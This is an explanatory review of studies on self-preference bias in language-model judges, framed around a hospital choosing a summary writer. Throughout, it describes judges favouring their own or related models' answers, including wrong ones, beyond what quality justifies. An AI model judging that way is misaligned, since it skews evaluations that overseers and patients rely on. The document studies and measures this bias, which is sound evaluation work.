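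Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's text more than the quality of the text justifies. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models to write its summaries and uses one of them as the judge. The judge picks its own model's summary for 70 of 100 patients. If clinicians would also pick that model's summary for 70 patients, the win rate is fair. If they would pick it for only 50, the judge has given its own model 20 wins too many. Studies of self-preference differ mainly in what they use in place of the clinicians' judgments.

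### Tasks with checkable answers

On some tasks a program can decide which answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues used the maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. They tested 11 judges against the same seven rivals and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Besides the own-win rate, they calculated two figures from the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right:

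legitimate share = own wins where the judge's answer was right / all own wins

harmful rate = own wins where the judge's answer was wrong / all cases where the judge's answer was wrong

The table gives the results of four judges on the maths problems, averaged over the seven rivals.

| Judge | Own-win rate | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
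| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Qwen2.5-72B was almost always right when it picked its own solution, but it also usually picked its own solution when that solution was wrong. Both can be true because its solutions were rarely wrong. Suppose exactly one solution is right in each of 1,000 comparisons, the judge's in 970 and the rival's in 30. If the judge picks its own solution in 940 of the 970 and 26 of the 30, about 97 percent of those picks are right, but its harmful rate, the share of its wrong solutions that it still picks, is 87 percent.

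Models that did better on a task were also better judges of it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. They also found that stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, though this was much less clear for programming. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on maths, according to the table.

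The 86.2 percent rate for Qwen2.5-72B is less reliable than it looks because it gives each of the seven rivals equal weight, however few cases that rival contributed. The rate was 100 percent against five of them, but 53 percent against GPT-4o and 50 percent against Mistral Small, the two rivals Qwen beat least often. Qwen rarely fails a problem that a 1-billion-parameter model can solve, so some of the 100 percent rates probably come from very few problems.

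This approach gives a firm standard of quality, but only where a program can check the answer. It also excludes every case where both answers are right, such as when a hospital compares two accurate summaries.

### Other judges as the standard

For text that no program can check, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use "gold judgments" as the measure of quality. These come from language models that did not write any of the answers. Their DBG score (difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

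DBG = judge's preference for its own answers − gold judge's preference for the same answers

If a judge picks its own model's answer in 70 percent of comparisons and the gold judge picks that model's answer in 60 percent, the DBG score is 0.10. A score above zero indicates self-preference, because subtracting the gold judge's rate removes the wins that the answers earned on quality.

The result is reliable only if the gold judgments are. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked theirs in a human study. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the method in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judgment. They found a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 between pairs of gold judges, which means the two judges disagreed on 16 to 20 percent of comparisons if each picked both sides about equally often. The gold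 judges may also share a preference that people don't have, such as one for detailed answers. A judge without that preference could then appear biased.

The formula has another weakness, which matters most for poor judges. Suppose a judge can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, so it chooses its own answer 50 percent of the time. If the gold judge prefers that model's answers in 30 percent of comparisons, the DBG score is +0.20, and if it prefers them in 70 percent, the score is −0.20. A weak writer therefore appears to favor its own answers and a strong writer appears to favor other models' answers, although both were guessing. *Beyond the Surface* assumes that a judge's self-preference is only weakly related to the gap in quality between the answers, but when a judge guesses, its measured self-preference is closely related to that gap.

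### Another model's wrong answer as a control

The same problem affects the harmful rate. A judge that could not solve a maths problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, no matter which model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked whether judges favour other models' wrong answers as often as their own.

They start with a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, either because it was wrong or because the gold judges thought it was worse. They then find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival's. The judge compares each losing answer with the same winning answer, in both orders, and the researchers record the probability it gives to a vote for the losing answer. The measure of self-preference is the average difference:

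excess = average of [P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)]

If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities should be about equal, so the excess should be about zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including both of the 2025 studies described above. The table below shows some of their results for AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

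| Judge | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-32B was more than twice as likely to choose a losing answer when it had written that answer itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B made more mistakes, but it gave losing answers a probability of about 50 percent whether or not it had written them. Without the control, Qwen2.5-0.5B looked the most biased of the eight judges and Qwen2.5-32B the least.

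Across judges and datasets, the control removed an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. This figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out four that involve news summaries. Some of the reductions exceed 100 percent because the judge favoured other models' losing answers over its own. Counting those as 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent.

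Most of the measured preference disappeared, but a statistically significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations. The 89.6 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 89.6 percent of judges are unbiased. The detailed results also don't support the lay summary on the conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which describes the figure as the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference.

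The remaining excess was largest in some of the bigger models. On the multiple-choice questions, it was 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. On the maths problems, it was 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B, based on only 20 problems, and −4 for Llama 3.3 70B. So the same judge can favour its own wrong answers on one task and not on another.

The control assumes that the two losing answers are about equally bad, but the method guarantees only that both lost to the same rival. Roytburg and colleagues tested this assumption twice, once using only models of similar ability and once using only answers containing the same mistake as the judge's own answer. When they averaged the results over maths, multiple-choice questions and programming, several of the small effects changed sign, but the three largest stayed positive in both tests.

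The test with matching mistakes helps check whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer only because it judges that answer correct. If so, it should rate another model's text just as highly when that text reaches the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-72B, the excess fell from 13 to 8 percentage points when the other model had made the same mistake, so judging the wrong answer correct may explain part of its preference. The excess stayed at 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama 3.3 70B, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

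On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 instead favoured other models' losing summaries over their own by 18 to 23 percentage points. This task is the closest to the hospital's, but the comparison may be unfair. The summaries compared with GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and could be better than GPT-4's even though both lost to the same rival.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the earlier findings to uncertainty, since judges were about as uncertain when their own answer was in the comparison as when it wasn't. But the control itself shows that judges mostly make the same mistakes whoever wrote the answer. They could also make those mistakes confidently, if they share a misconception with the models that wrote the wrong answers. In either case, the judge would be a poor choice for the hospital, but replacing it with a different model of similar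 ability might not help.

### Pairs of equal quality

A judge may also favour its own text when neither answer is worse. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer the same 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and scored 9.25 and 9.375.

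Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer and equal pairs by two other models. In the second kind, the researchers designated one answer as the target in advance. Self-preference is the difference between two rates:

self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of pairs where it picks the target in both orders

The second rate is necessary because some judges change their verdict whenever the order changes. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7 percent of pairs and the target in both orders in 0.7 percent, so the difference was almost exactly zero. The first rate alone could look like a strong bias against its own text.

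| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers, and 3 were neutral. The average bias across all 20 was only about +2 percentage points, so reporting only the average would have hidden large biases in both directions.

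Yang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether these judges could pick the better answer when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven judges did so less than 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 managed only 55 percent, barely better than guessing. That is surprisingly low for a reasoning model, so the prompt, which asked for a single letter, may not have suited it. Of the 13 judges that reached 80 percent, 6 favoured themselves by more than 8 percentage points, 4 disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and 3 were in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored highest on this test and also had the strongest self-preference, so a judge that is good at recognizing better answers can still be biased.

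These results depend on whether the paired answers were equal. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points over half the time, so a difference of 0.25 is well within their disagreement. Three experts also sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, with an emphasis on close cases, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini consistently overrate the way Claude writes, then Claude's "equal" answers are slightly worse, and Claude would be right to pick the other one. This could explain some of the 23-point gap, but the gap seems too large for it to explain all of it.

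Yang, Hu and colleagues also argue that subtracting the second rate removes a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. This works only if the judge's own answers don't match those preferences. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one. It would pick its own answer in every pair but the target in only half, and score +50 points. If the extra length adds no quality, the effect is still self-preference, because the judge's model gets wins it doesn't deserve. But the judge would give the same advantage to any other model that wrote at the same length.

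### One answer, eight judges

Instead of matching different answers, an evaluator can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered every question. The same eight then scored all the answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from first to eighth, without seeing which model had written which answer. The main measure is the shift in rank:

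shift = average place from the seven other judges − place from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the shift is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so how well the model writes doesn't count for or against it.

The average shift was 1.22 places out of a possible 7 in a list of eight answers. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, and correcting for answer order made no difference. Ansari and colleagues also report the own-win rate and the number of extra points a judge gives its own answer, compared with the other judges' average score. The next table compares all three measures for five of the judges. Its first two columns of figures are derived from the own-win rates and the shifts.

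| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place others gave them | Shift | Extra points (0–5 scale) | Own-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

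Claude Opus 5 looks extremely biased on own-win rate, unbiased on points and moderately biased on shift. Its high own-win rate is mostly deserved, since the other judges also thought its answers were the best. But the shift probably understates its preference, because an answer that other judges rank second can rise only one place, and Opus raised its answers by almost exactly that much. This makes it hard to tell whether Opus is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had much more room to rise.

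Conversely, a judge can favor its own answers and still have a low own-win rate. This happened with both Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest of the eight but which ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Qwen3.5-122B gave its own answers 0.64 extra points, one of the largest increases in the study, but they still ranked near the bottom.

Scores are hard to compare because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94 percent of the competing answers. This can happen when a judge scores every answer harshly. Rankings avoid the problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

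In another part of the study, the models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average shift was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Qwen3.5-122B had the best overall ranking after two turns and the worst after eight. Over those turns, its own-win rate fell from 73 to 30 percent, while its shift stayed positive, going from +0.62 to +0.41. The own-win rate mostly followed the quality of the conversations.

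### The other judges are not the truth

A shift shows that a judge ranks its own answers differently than the other judges do, but the others may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol might rank its answers near the top because it recognizes a correct but unusual treatment that seven other models miss. Only people with the relevant expertise can settle this, and the physicians' review was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published their results. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked the answers only once.

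Even so, some of the eight judges must have overrated their own answers. Whatever the correct ranking is, every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the eight models' correct win rates must average 50 percent. The judges gave their own answers win rates that average 65 percent, which is about 15 percentage points, or about 1.07 places, too high. This is slightly less than the reported 1.22 places because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, so the judges rank each other's answers slightly too low.

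Guessing explains little of this excess, because it pulls every win rate towards 50 percent, including the one a judge gives its own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers a win rate of 89.5 percent, while the other judges' rankings imply about 48 percent. We still can't tell from this gap which judges are wrong, because the correct ranking could be closer to Sol's than to the others'.

### What survives the controls

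Under each of these methods, some judges still prefer their own text, but the preference is smaller and less widespread than raw own-win rates suggest. The evidence does not support a standard correction, such as subtracting ten points whenever a model judges itself. Even for the same model, the direction of the preference can differ between studies. Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers to AlpacaEval questions by 7 percentage points, while Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it disfavoured them by 6. Both results could be correct, because the first test used only answers that had lost to a rival's and the second used only pairs of equal quality.

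The kind of task matters too. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models as they revised texts to meet instructions a program could check, and found little or no self-preference. In the clinical study, the judges had to weigh accuracy, usefulness and completeness against each other, which leaves more room for taste. The clinical study is also the only one of the five main studies in which every judge favoured its own answers. It used the newest models, but the studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that self-preference is growing.

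An effect of this size matters most when the candidates are close. In the clinical study, the models in second to sixth place had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6. Using any one of these models as the only judge could easily have changed their order. But no plausible amount of self-preference would have moved the smaller Qwen model from last place to first.

The hospital can check for self-preference by having both candidate models pick the better summary in each of the same 100 pairs. Suppose model A picks its own summary for 80 patients and model B picks its own for 60. Both models must then have picked their own summaries for at least 40 of the same patients. For each of those patients, either the two summaries are equally good or at least one judge picked the worse one. A judge that guesses could also produce this overlap, so it doesn't prove self-preference, but these pairs are the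 most useful ones for clinicians to grade. If clinicians who don't know which model wrote which summary mostly choose A's, then B has been overrating its own summaries.

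## Does the preference extend to related models and to machine text in general?

A hospital that never lets a model judge its own summaries may still choose a judge related to the writer in ways that could give the summaries an unfair advantage. Suppose the judge is Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model. The writer might be a smaller Qwen2.5 model, which belongs to the same family, meaning the same developer's line of models. It might also be another company's model that was trained on text Qwen produced. Even a model with no known connection to Qwen may make many of the same mistakes. And if the hospital compares machine summaries with its physicians' own, the judge could favor the machine summaries because a language model wrote them.

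### Same family, measured on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered the same 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's answers. For each prompt, the judge's scores total six points across the four families, and each family appears in three pairs, so the four support values always add up to 6/3 = 2.

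| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's average for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

The lift compares how different judges score the same family's answers. The last column, calculated from the first column of figures, compares how one judge scores different families' answers. The Qwen judge gave the other families an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, which is 0.160 less than it gave Qwen. The Yi judge gave the others an average of 0.501, slightly more than it gave Yi. In the last column, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks fair, even though their lifts are identical.

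The algebra shows why. The support that judge j gives family c can be split into

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is the amount by which family c's average support, across all four judges, differs from 0.5. The remainder, g(j, c), is the extra support that this particular judge gives this particular family. The b values add up to zero, because one family's wins are another's losses. The g values add up to zero for each judge and also for each family. So if a judge gives its own family f an extra g(f, f), its g values for the other three families average −g(f, f)/3, and so do the other three judges' g values for family f. This gives

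same judge, own family minus the others = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

same family, own judge minus the others = 4/3 × g(f, f)

In the second comparison, b(f) cancels because every judge saw the same answers. Qwen's average support is (0.620 + 3 × 0.544)/4 = 0.563, so b is 0.063 and g is 0.057. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 0.084 and 0.076, which add up to 0.160. Yi's average support is 0.440, so b is −0.060 and g is again 0.057. These become −0.080 and 0.076, which add up to −0.004. Both judges have the same bias toward their own model, but Qwen's judge looks more biased because Qwen's answers were popular with the judges as a group, and Yi's judge looks unbiased because Yi's answers were unpopular.

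The average lift across the four families was 6.7 percentage points. This is somewhat larger than a judge's departure from neutrality, because the other three judges favour their own families too and so slightly underrate the family in question. If all four judges are about equally biased, the lift is 4/3 of each judge's preference for its own family, which is then about 5 points.

### How firm the family result is

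A judge might favour its family's answers because they have a real merit that other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had two researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding their shared verdicts to the statistical analysis barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the labels were noisy. The judges matched the shared verdicts only 57 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for always guessing the most common label.

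The average lift stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, though it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge lowered it from 0.067 to 0.037. A repeat with smaller judges gave an average lift of 0.066, but the separate lifts for Qwen and Llama were too small to rule out chance.

The judges' sensitivity to order probably hides part of the preference. They reversed 55 percent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma judge reversed 79 percent. Random mistakes alone can't explain these rates, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Reversed pairs count as 0.5 for both families, so they pull the lift towards zero. The lift was 0.211 among pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are a selected set that gives more weight to the steadier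 Qwen judge.

This may not be purely a family effect. The paper says that no judge scored its own text. But the larger models in the main test and the smaller models in the repeat judged the same answers, and the paper names no other models that could have written them. I don't see how the statement could be true of both tests. If it is false for one of them, that test's lift includes some self-preference.

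Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two effects by using human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer on six criteria, and the nine models scored the answers too. In simplified form, the analysis assumes that

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + same-family preference

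The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the same-family term applies only to answers from related models. For a judge with a leniency of 0.15, a slope of 0.8 and a same-family preference of 0.02, an answer that people scored 0.9 would get 0.87 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.89 if a related model did.

The GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families higher than the human scores warranted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did this for both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. Controlling for answer length barely changed these results, and the GPT and Claude preferences remained when other language models' scores replaced the human scores.

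The human scores are the weak point. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. All three people gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but nearly every answer scored high, so they would often have agreed by chance. Noisy human scores capture only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can look like bias.

### Weaker and contrary results

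*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a judge scored one model's answer above that judge's average for all three answers. They subtracted the same figure for human raters, then compared judges from the model's family with other judges. The result for same-family judges was 0.028 standard deviations higher for Sarvam, 0.008 lower for Llama and 0.035 lower for Qwen, and chance could easily explain all three differences.

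This test was careful but had limited power to detect a small effect. Only two of the 40 judges were Qwen models and two were Llama models. The judges also scored each criterion as 0, 1 or 2, so a slight preference would usually not change the score. In a pairwise comparison between two similar answers, the same preference could decide the winner. This may partly explain why Awuni and colleagues found an effect and Mukherjee's group did not, though the languages, tasks and models also differed.

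*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots respond unsafely to prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 served as judges and were also among the models tested. The researchers analysed 7,489 separate verdicts, allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. They found that a judge's odds of failing a response were about 30 percent lower if the response came from its own model family. For example, a response with a 30 percent chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have a 23 percent chance under a related one. A chart of failure rates under each judge showed no strong sign of this favouritism.

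*CAREBench* therefore does show a modest bias, but it probably doesn't test whether judges favor related models. The analysis covered responses from five models, and the only family matches among them appear to be each judge with itself. The paper also shows how easily a chart can hide a modest bias when the models differ greatly in quality.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) provides a closer test of related models. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges chose the more constructive of two pieces of feedback on a story, and smaller models from the same three families had written much of the feedback. The researchers report that judges had only minor preferences for feedback from their own family. However, many of the smaller models had been trained further for this task, which may have changed the style they shared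 with the larger ones.

These studies suggest that judges from some model families favor related models by a few percentage points, with no reliable way to predict which families. Llama had the smallest lift in the study by Awuni and colleagues and no family preference in the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, but I still wouldn't assume that a Llama judge will score related models fairly on a new task.

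### When one model learned from another

Developers often train a model on text from a stronger model, because such text is cheap and plentiful. The trained model can pick up the stronger model's habits, such as how it orders points, which phrases it uses often and what it includes in an answer. If the stronger model later serves as the judge, it may give higher scores to answers that show those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*, which concerns overlap between the source of a model's training text and its judge.

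Suppose the hospital trains a small Llama model on 5,000 summaries written by GPT-5.4, then asks GPT-5.4 to compare the Llama model's summaries with those of a model trained on physicians' summaries. Neither candidate belongs to the judge's family, so a rule against related judges would allow the comparison, even though one candidate was trained on the judge's own writing. The hospital knows this because it did the training, but with a commercial model it may be unable to find out whose text the developer used.

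Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, offer some evidence that inherited training matters. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 pictures and scored all twelve models' captions. The researchers put each judge's scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness, then did the same for the scores each caption writer received to remove differences in quality. A positive result means a judge rated a writer higher than the other judges did.

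LLaVA-1.5, an early model of this kind, gave its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision scores of +1.40 and +1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses one of its components and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. The study also included four models built on Qwen language models. Nine of the twelve scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four. One of the four, Molmo, comes from a different developer, so a shared component can link models even when their developers differ.

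These figures are better evidence of the preference's direction than of its size. The second adjustment gives every writer's scores the same spread, so a result of +1.40 could come from a large difference in the original scores or a very small one. The study also can't separate the effect of training text from that of shared components, because LLaVA's successors inherited both.

The test for model families also works here. The hospital can score the same summaries with a second judge whose output was not used to train the student, and see whether the student's advantage shrinks.

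### Similar mistakes without a known connection

Two models can also resemble each other without any documented link, for example because their developers trained them on much of the same web text. Awuni and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025), which found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

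One way to measure this similarity is to compare the models' mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions (20 percent of 20 percent of 100). If they are both wrong on 15, they have much more in common than their accuracy would suggest. Some of the excess may be due to questions that are hard for every model, so the evaluator should compare several pairs before deciding that one is unusually close.

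Model family is a poor guide to this kind of similarity. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the scores that judges gave to the same answers, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and a pair of Qwen3 models came fourth. Similar scoring doesn't prove that two judges would favour each other's writing, but Koyama and colleagues observed strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, also from different companies. They couldn't tell whether shared training data or similar design was responsible, because the developers haven't disclosed enough about either.

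For the hospital, shared mistakes are more dangerous than shared style, because even a judge from another company may approve the writer's errors.

### Machine text against human text

Language models may prefer any machine writing to human writing. Comparing judges from different families can't detect this, because a preference that all the judges share cancels out of the lift. The comparison needs human judges, such as clinicians who aren't told whether a machine or a physician wrote each summary.

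Some evidence suggests that language-model judges share a standard that differs from people's. Mukherjee and colleagues had five judges from five developers grade answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When they scored how natural the language was, the average correlation was 0.356 among judges and 0.357 among people, but only 0.207 between judges and people. The gap was much smaller for whether an answer met the task's requirements, which is easier to verify. There the correlation was 0.418 between judges and people, and 0.474 among people.

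The paper's health examples suggest what such a standard might leave out. A parent asked which department should stitch a child's cut forehead without leaving a large scar. The machine response recommended a plastic surgeon, while the human view also reflected cost, access and the fact that other doctors can treat many such cuts well. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the gap but don't show how large it is. All the answers in the study were machine-written, so it can't show directly that judges prefer machine-written answers to human ones.

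*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models favour text generated by large language models. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI's finding has at least three possible explanations. The models may favour their own text, favour machine text in general, or fail to detect what makes the human work better.

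Adding another model's text would help to separate the first two. Suppose a judge prefers its own summaries to the physicians' for 70 of 100 patients, and prefers an unrelated model's summaries to the same physicians' for 68. If clinicians rate the two models' summaries as equally good, very little of the judge's preference is specifically for its own text. If the judge had instead preferred the unrelated model's summaries for only 50 patients, most of its preference would be for its own text.

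If the hospital wants to know whether either of two models writes as well as its physicians, a general preference for machine text will favor the models, and adding more language-model judges won't remove that advantage. The preference doesn't matter if the hospital is only choosing between the two models, because both get the same advantage and their order stays the same.

### When the preference changes a ranking

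A related judge can change the order of two candidates only if its preference for one is large enough to overcome the other's lead. Suppose neutral judges would prefer system A's summary to system B's for 53 of 100 patients. If a judge from B's family switched 5 of those verdicts to B, A would win only 48 and B would come first. If A had started with 60, the same judge would leave it with 55, and A would still come first. If both systems belong to the judge's family, most of the preference cancels out.

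Leads that small are common among the best models. In a May 2026 snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval, the typical gap between adjacent models was 1.09 percentage points, and 8 of the 9 gaps were smaller than the average lift of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured. They note that the lift and the leaderboard's win rates are different quantities, so only their rough sizes can be compared. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that, with direct scores, a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the judges' self-preference. Average scores in that study were mostly between 0.90 and 1.

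In *CAREBench*, judges were more lenient towards models from their own family, by 0.35 on the scale of the paper's statistical analysis. GPT-5.4 did worse than the next-worst model by about 0.8, so leniency of that size could not have lifted it out of last place. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi were all within 0.11 of one another, so a single judge related to one of them could easily have changed their order.

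Awuni and colleagues also report that when one candidate had a related judge, 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families. Family preference probably explains only part of that difference. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2 and 13 percent of outcomes, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58 percent, largely because it often picked whichever answer came first.

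If the hospital can't find a judge unrelated to both candidates, it can run the earlier self-preference check with one judge from each candidate's family instead of the candidates themselves. If the same system wins under both judges, family preference alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

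## What causes self-preference, and what reduces it?

A judge might favour its own text because it recognizes the text, because the wording is familiar, or because it repeats mistakes it made when writing. The remedy depends on the cause. Rewording a hospital summary might stop the judge from recognizing it, but that won't help if the model misread a dose in the notes when writing the summary and approves the wrong dose because it misreads the notes the same way when judging.

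### Recognizing its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models that are better at recognizing their own text also favour it more. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B summarized news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. The researchers asked it, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

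The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both became more than 90 percent accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training, so better writing does not explain the rise. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference, so training alone did not add self-preference beyond what recognition would predict.

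This is suggestive, but the two tests are very similar. In both, a model chooses between two summaries, so a model trained to choose its own may keep doing so when asked which is better. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully establish the cause, and they did not use human ratings to check whether the preferred summaries were better.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, took the opposite approach, making the judge's own text harder for the judge to recognize. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The table shows results for four judges before and after the change. The first two columns of figures cover only cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

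| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | Chose the right answer, after | Recognized its own text, before | Recognized its own text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations, and the changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Both results support the idea that a judge reacts to its own wording.

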